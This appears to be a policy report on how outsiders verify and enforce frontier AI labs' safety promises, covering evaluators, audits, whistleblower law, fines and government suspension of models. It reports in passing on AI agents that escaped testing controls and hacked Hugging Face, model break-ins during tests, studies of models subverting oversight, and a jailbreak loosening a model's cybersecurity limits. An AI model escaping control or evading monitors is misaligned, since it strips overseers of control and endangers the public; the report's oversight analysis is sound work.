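Frontier training occupies large computing clusters, so a pause leaves physical traces. To verify it, an outsider would need the logs of every job on those clusters from before the pause until after it, and an account of any computing power the developer rents elsewhere. They would also need to talk to staff, because a log may not show that a job labelled as a safety test is really the paused run.

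Four kinds of checker can get at some of this evidence.

| Route | Access | Independence | Who chooses and pays | What the checker may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a finished report | The report, often with the redacted passages, and answers to questions | Can be high, but the reviewer needs the developer's goodwill to be let in again | Usually the developer chooses; some reviewers refuse payment | Conclusions, after the developer's redactions |
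| Compliance audit | Records that show whether the developer kept each promise | Depends on the rules for auditors | Usually the developer does both, unless a law provides otherwise | Often nothing, unless a law requires publication |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, documents and staff, for weeks or longer | Varies; some evaluators also do other business with the developer | The developer chooses; it pays some and not others | Findings, subject to redactions and sometimes to approval |
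| Protected whistleblower | Whatever the employee's job reveals | The developer pays the employee's salary but does not set the scope | Nobody; the employee volunteers | Under SB 53, protection covers reports to certain people and authorities, not to the public |

### Reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public Risk Report omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review in version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, along with the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. That version also formally requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly.

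The Trust's power to approve reviewers makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a sympathetic one. But the Trust can only accept or refuse the company's candidates. It also normally receives a Risk Report after the decision to proceed, so a review it requests would probably arrive when the models are already in use.

METR's reviews in 2026 appear to have been voluntary. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed its five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR thought that publishing any of the five would put Anthropic at some disadvantage without significantly improving public understanding, although it added a qualification about one of them. This modest finding gives other readers a reason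 to trust the redactions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies at once. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information about how it monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. METR assessed companies rather than single models and intends to repeat the exercise periodically, so a developer can't avoid a check simply by keeping its best model unreleased, though it can decline to take part.

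The sharpest dispute came in November, over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup but put it below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a fuller private text. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also thought it "plausible" that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

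Anthropic's public statement was a defensible summary of its central estimate, but it conveyed more confidence than the private version, and readers who saw only the public version could not have discovered this. A drafter could ask the reviewer to compare the two and state publicly whether the public version gives a fair impression of the private one.

METR also made its own estimate in an 11-week investigation. It found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. The comparison is with Anthropic's own earlier pace, which is close to what the company's research threshold calls for. The interval includes 2, so this measurement alone could not show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Ajeya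 Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, concluded from the findings that Anthropic had apparently crossed it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its review. The review may have hastened that decision, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold. On the day the review was published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also promised an analysis of where the company stood.

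Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

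There is good reason to keep some details secret, but METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on one group's reading of ambiguous material. Giving a second group the same access would reduce that reliance without publishing anything sensitive.

### Audits and the White House accord

A compliance audit tests whether a developer did what it promised in its own documents. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. SB 53 does not require audits, and a developer can comply with the law while making very little use of outside assessors.

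An audit can find failures that a reviewer of a finished report would miss, because an auditor works through the promises one by one and asks for proof of each. A promise to publish an analysis within 30 days is easy to audit from dated records, and so is a promise to run classifiers on all outside traffic. But when the standard is "sufficiently minimize", as it is for safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an auditor can do little more than check that somebody decided the safeguards were sufficient. Developers with vague frameworks could therefore fare better in the annual audit, unless the law requires auditors to list the commitments that were too vague to test.

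The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for outside checks. National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
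3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

In that account, all four layers are worded with "should", where a binding contract would normally use "shall" or "will". The firmest language is the companies' agreement to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord also suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Both leading signatories have since described their obligation in stronger terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to what companies "pledged", and OpenAI has written that it "agreed" to independent assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics can quote those statements if either company drops its evaluators, but the accord carries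 no penalty.

The accord also leaves most of the design open. It has no test of an auditor's independence or qualifications, no method for the audit and no duty to publish the result. It does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem either. The committee could be the most useful part, because directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch. For that to happen, the auditor would need to report directly to the committee, without management editing the findings first.

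### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss harm during internal deployment and weaknesses in the controls around a model, such as monitors that don't cover every use of it.

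Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound. Most of the failures of 2026 involved unmonitored traffic, leaky test environments or slow staff responses, which someone who tests only the model would not see.

Access does not help outside investigators much if they lack time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Such delegation is hard to avoid because there are so many records to check. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for break-ins, and a person who spent one minute on each would need about 2,350 hours, more than a year of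 full-time work.

### What Anthropic has granted

In September, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic itself lists independence as a requirement, which includes holding no equity in the company. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic's business, but their joint group gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic.

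METR is a stronger example. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and computing credits. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

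METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier don't, but they see less than METR.

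These terms are better than the earlier ones, which covered METR's November report and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and some architectural details as examples of the new categories. Evidence about what speeds up research doesn't fit neatly into any of these examples, so METR's next report on the subject will show how narrow the categories are.

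Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because Anthropic can choose its examiners and send them away, which a bank can't do.

### What OpenAI has granted

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise on 12 September, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The agreements cover different subjects on different terms.

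- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their oversight. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code, data and training results and can question intermediate versions of models.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Within that run it can set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October.
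- Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, examining OpenAI's alignment tests. It will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. To Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this looks like contract work.

The published terms give OpenAI a lot of control. It approves Transluce's staff and decides each request for further access. It can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

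MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. If an engineer wanted to tell Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, OpenAI would learn of the contact before Apollo heard the details. Apollo could then publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The confirmation rule reasonably stops an assessor from publishing rumours, but the contact rule will deter the employees with the most to report.

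Transluce may not publish anything about unreleased models, but its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The White House accord recommends this reporting line.

The assessors have some protection against a misleading result. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Any drafter should include these rights, because they put little burden on a cooperative developer and reveal when a developer doesn't cooperate.

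### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objected that an independent investigation would not leave OpenAI the final say on much of what it covers. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

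OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and aimed at the tools that matter most for safety claims. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

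The critics are right about the promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Transluce had no motive to understate it. But these are pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a broader assessment for early 2027. The assessors will see training records and unreleased models that few outsiders have seen. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme for this reason but insists that it falls short.

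In a later post, Mowshowitz extends the criticism to both companies. He thinks that even with good intentions, they found full access expensive and annoying to grant because they have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's shortfall seems smaller, since METR states few exceptions. A drafter can avoid the argument by replacing the phrase "employee-like access" with a list of systems, such as code, training logs, monitoring alerts and internal messages. Anyone could then see which ones the developer had withheld.

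### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a problem that no outsider has thought to ask about. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report such problems. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate.

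An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If a dismissed employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and show reports and responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it.

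The main weakness of this protection is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a filter is off would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law. That may not help if the developer has broken only a voluntary policy. An Anthropic employee who reported a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the state might have to argue that the policy counts as a legal framework, or that the breach created a serious danger.

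Anthropic's internal reporting channel partly fills this gap, because it covers breaches of the policy whether or not they are illegal. The company updated its rules on such reports and on retaliation in February 2026 and published them in March. It added more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route could matter a good deal, since someone who sees one odd log entry will rarely be sure enough to make an accusation. But the company investigates itself, so an employee who distrusts its answer has to take the concern outside the company.

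An embedded evaluator would be an obvious person for an employee to take concerns to, but SB 53 does not include evaluators on its list of protected recipients. OpenAI's contact rule makes that omission more serious, because the company would know before an employee spoke to Apollo. Lawmakers could add evaluators to the list and bar developers from requiring advance notice of conversations with them.

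## Penalties and government power to stop a model

An evaluator or an employee can show that a developer has broken a promise, but someone else has to penalize the developer or stop the model. Regulators and courts have several ways to impose financial penalties but far fewer ways to stop a model. When the US government suspended one in June 2026, it apparently relied on an export control law.

### How a promise acquires legal force

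SB 53 attaches a civil penalty to a developer's own text. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer is liable if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its own framework.

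Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer or rival who finds a breach has to persuade that office to sue.

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2025), a law firm's blog, the law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not misstate whether they have carried out or complied with their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

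The first part of the ban is broader than the duty to comply because it isn't limited to the framework. It could cover a Risk Report, a system card or a chief executive's blog post. Anthropic's February Risk Report shows how the exemption might work. The company rated one weapons risk "very low" partly because it wrongly believed that its classifiers covered contractors' chats. Nothing suggests bad faith, so a case would depend on whether the belief was reasonable. One relevant fact would be whether anyone had checked the traffic before publication. There is no sign that California has considered such a case.

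SB 53's ban on false statements works better against lies than against broken promises. If a developer writes "we will pause" and means it, a later change of mind doesn't make the statement false. Breaking such a promise would breach SB 53 only if the promise was part of the developer's framework.

Lawmakers amended the bill to add the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

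### Why it matters which document is the legal one

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, a difference that could decide a case. The policy promises an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days. Suppose that this promise appeared only in the policy and that Anthropic took 60 days. The Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that the policy counts as part of the legal framework. If the promise appeared in the compliance framework, the state would only have to prove when the 30 days began and when Anthropic finished the analysis.

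Mowshowitz concludes from the two documents that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if necessary. A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic, as with its roadmap, may set itself more ambitious goals in a document that can't lead to a fine.

Having two documents is defensible as long as readers can tell which promises the law covers. Readers now have to compare the texts clause by clause, and the company may still dispute their conclusion. A statute could require each developer to publish a single list of its safety commitments and mark those that belong to its legal framework. It could also treat unmarked commitments as binding, so that any ambiguity would count against the developer.

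### Deceptive promises and tort claims

A developer can also face legal consequences for a document it calls voluntary. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has to show that a claim or omission would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

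Specific claims are the easiest to challenge. The FTC would have a strong case against a developer that told customers it had tested a model in a particular way when it had skipped the tests. Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" would be almost impossible to challenge. Like SB 53, the law on deception therefore has the side effect of giving companies a reason to be vague.

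The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order governing the company's conduct, and seek civil penalties if the company breaks it. This makes the first case slow, but the order could legally bind a developer to its own promise.

Tort law allows people to claim damages for injuries. To prove negligence, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Even a voluntary safety framework could help them, because a developer that called a safeguard necessary and then left it out would struggle to argue that nobody could reasonably have expected the safeguard.

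Several governments have already combined these claims against OpenAI, though over ordinary use of its chatbot. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes Florida's ten-count suit, which includes claims of deceptive practices, negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Florida is also suing Altman personally. The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's effects on users by mid-November. British Columbia has sued over a school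 shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

Tort law has two serious weaknesses as a way to enforce safety frameworks. It usually requires an injury, so it usually can't penalize a developer that skips a safeguard but harms no one. It also works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company could pay at most $100 billion and its model caused $1 trillion of damage, nine tenths of the loss would fall on others, and the threat of a lawsuit would give the company an incentive to prevent only the tenth it could pay.

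According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

### What the fines amount to

The table compares the maximum fines with OpenAI's revenue, using an annual rate of $70 billion. That figure comes from a September 2026 press report based on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

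| Law | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI would need to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 7.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | About 7.5 or 22.5 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

Three per cent of a full year's turnover at that level would be $2.1 billion. OpenAI's ceiling would probably be lower for now, because the EU calculates it from the previous financial year's turnover and the company is growing quickly.

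A developer that is deciding whether to break a rule will also consider its chance of being caught. The expected penalty is the probability that an authority finds a breach and punishes it, multiplied by the fine:

Expected penalty = probability of a finding × fine

If a violation has a 10 per cent chance of drawing the maximum penalty, the expected penalty is $100,000 in California, or about 45 seconds of OpenAI's revenue. In the EU it is $210 million, or a little over a day's revenue.

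Suppose delaying a model by a month would cost the developer $500 million. The expected European fine would exceed that cost if the probability of a finding were above 24 per cent (500 ÷ 2,100). Even if California were certain to find the breach, its fine would exceed the cost only if the state proved more than 500 violations and won the maximum for each. SB 53's penalty section doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted each day of a month's unlawful release as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $30 million, still far below the cost of the delay.

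By contrast, Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance and good documentation. This is fair for duties that cost little to meet. If publishing a required report costs $50,000, the expected fine exceeds that cost if the chance of being found in violation is above 5 per cent. The same fine may be enough to make a company publish a framework but far too small to make it hold back a model.

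States can also increase the expected penalty by raising the chance of finding a violation. Doubling that chance has the same effect as doubling the fine. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that in late 2025 California's Attorney General announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". But SB 53's maximum fine is too low to deter a developer from breaking an expensive promise, even if the chance of a finding is 100 per cent.

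The calculation leaves out legal costs, bad publicity, court orders and penalties under other laws. The state's main case so far relies on those other laws.

### Enforcement so far

No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI disputed the first complaint, which concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. The second complaint, about the Astra releases, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Attorney General does not appear to have acted publicly on either complaint, and the Midas Project can't sue for the penalty.

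California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on broader laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on violations of other laws.

OpenAI's assurances are central to the state's claim. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. If a court accepts this argument, a voluntary promise could create legal risk for a developer in California even if it is not part of an SB 53 framework.

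In its suit against OpenAI, California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted only 80 losses of control, the penalty against the two named defendants would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), but it would be $5 billion if the court counted each of a million users who had received a misleading statement.

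The other remedies may matter more than a fine. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments. An order requiring these safeguards would affect how OpenAI develops models more directly than a fine would. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it takes misalignment seriously and would continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General.

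Four non-profit groups seek a more drastic remedy in a suit dated 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and argue that the companies "must be stopped" because they have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property, which may be difficult here. A judge would also probably hesitate to halt an industry on such general grounds.

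The groups support their case with the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. This makes candid risk reports harder to get, because a developer's lawyers will now read each draft as possible evidence.

The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The investigation doesn't appear to have led to any public charges. In Europe, the AI Office had not announced any fines by early December following its August information requests and its inquiries into the agents' attacks.

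### The European Commission's power over a model

A developer can pay a fine and carry on, so governments sometimes need the power to stop the activity itself. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a limited power to do this for general-purpose models.

Besides demanding information and evaluating a model, the Commission can use Article 93 of the Act to request one or more of the following measures:

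- The developer must take appropriate steps to meet its obligations under the Act.
- The developer must reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
- The developer must restrict access to the model on the European market, withdraw the model or recall it.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. SB 53 also gives a company's promises legal force, but the EU process has the advantage that a regulator must first find them adequate.

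The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover. It could in theory pay the fine and keep selling, but would be taking a large risk with one of its biggest markets.

The power is limited mainly because it covers only models on the European market. Huijts (2026), a competition lawyer, points out that the Act doesn't cover most internal models because it exempts research and testing. The Commission could therefore take a model away from European customers, but it probably couldn't stop OpenAI from training one in the United States or testing it as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. Most measures developers took in 2026, such as halting reinforcement learning, concerned activities outside the Commission's authority.

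### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop use of a model within hours, without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for non-US nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to sort them by nationality. Its other models remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

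Officials never published the order, which Anthropic described as an export control directive that cited "national security authorities". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

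That law lets the department privately send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that export chips to China. For the Anthropic models, the requirement covered every foreign national, including those in the United States. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Just Security calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

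If this account of the legal basis is correct, the law fit the case poorly. The government was concerned about a jailbreak that weakened Fable 5's limits on some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and it is not obvious that this involves the development of weapons of mass destruction. The order may have rested on a different provision, but outsiders cannot check without the order's text.

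Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the arguments on both sides. If officials believed the jailbreak would give foreigners dangerous abilities, it made sense to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Anthropic's apparent reply was that the jailbreak was narrow and that competitors' models could do the same things. If such a finding justified a recall, few models could stay on the market.

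The Commerce Department ended the 18-day suspension on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The episode shows that a government can do real damage to a developer far faster than a court could. But the government published no criteria for suspending the model or allowing it to restart, so other developers could not learn what would get their own models suspended. The secrecy also made it hard to rule out favouritism. Just Security noted speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. An export order also doesn't restrict a company's American staff from using a model internally, and some of the most serious risks arise from internal use.

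Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### Bills in Congress

Federal bills would supply that process in very different ways. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme. A developer that released a system without doing so would owe at least $1 million a day. A daily fine would settle how to count violations, but the minimum would be about half of one per cent of OpenAI's daily revenue at its reported rate. The ban on release would matter more than the fine if a court could enforce it.

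A bill from Rep. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban avoids any argument about when a pause should end, but it still needs a test for superintelligence that works before anyone has built it. The difficulty of defining a threshold for automated research suggests that such a test would be hard to devise.

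Neither bill had become law by early December. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

On 30 November Amodei proposed five elements of a federal law for frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposal in detail.

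1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
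3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds.

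The power to block training and internal use is the most important addition to current law, because neither SB 53 nor the Commission's market powers provide it. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, which developers could get around with more efficient training methods. But a cap is much easier to enforce than a capability threshold, and his essay gives no values for the thresholds.

"Unacceptable risk" is also as vague in a statute as in a company's policy, though it would be less dangerous there because the company would no longer interpret it alone. A bill would still have to specify what evidence an agency needs, how quickly it must decide, how a company can appeal and what would let the work resume. Without those details, the law could repeat the problems of the Fable 5 order.

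The waiting period has a simpler trigger, because an agency wouldn't have to prove that a model was dangerous. Amodei compares it to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying out. Regulators would still need to decide which models are "much more capable" than their predecessors, and a company could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements.

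Mowshowitz supports the proposals but worries that they would be hard to enforce. He can't see how a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would struggle to game. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts consider the whole plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's, and the two differ most in their final aim. OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", even if researchers align such a system perfectly. It argues that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow.

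Before passing the first threshold, developers would have to meet criteria focused on whether people can monitor a model. OpenAI chose this focus because its more capable models have become harder to monitor. Earlier in November, Pachocki had suggested that developers commit to common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. He did not name the milestone in that proposal.

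The link to monitoring is a good idea because it makes the right to proceed depend on a safeguard that researchers can test. But InfoCom points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Without an enforcer, it is a joint promise to pause that any company could gain by breaking. Amodei's plan is less ambitious about the eventual limit but much clearer that someone other than the developer should be able to stop a model.

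An agreement among developers to respect common limits could also raise problems under European competition law. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on safety standards may be lawful if they don't stop other companies from entering the market or expanding. Agreeing to limit capability is more like agreeing to limit output than agreeing on a testing method is. If a law imposed the limit, the companies would not have to agree on it.

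### China, regulatory capture and the states

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the time lost depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a new model doubled the speed, a 90-day wait would set an American developer back by 45 days. Waiting 90 days for each of four such models would set it back by 180 days, roughly the lower end of the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei estimates. If each model made research only 1.1 times as fast, the total setback would be about 33 days.

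The objection is therefore weak while AI contributes little to research, but strong once models can greatly accelerate it, which is also when a wait would be most useful. Amodei responds that the United States should slow China as well, by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights and secret methods from theft. Mowshowitz identifies MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that Amodei supports for this purpose. Export controls could preserve some of the lead, but they wouldn't make a Chinese developer more careful. If the lead shrank anyway, Congress would face pressure to shorten the wait.

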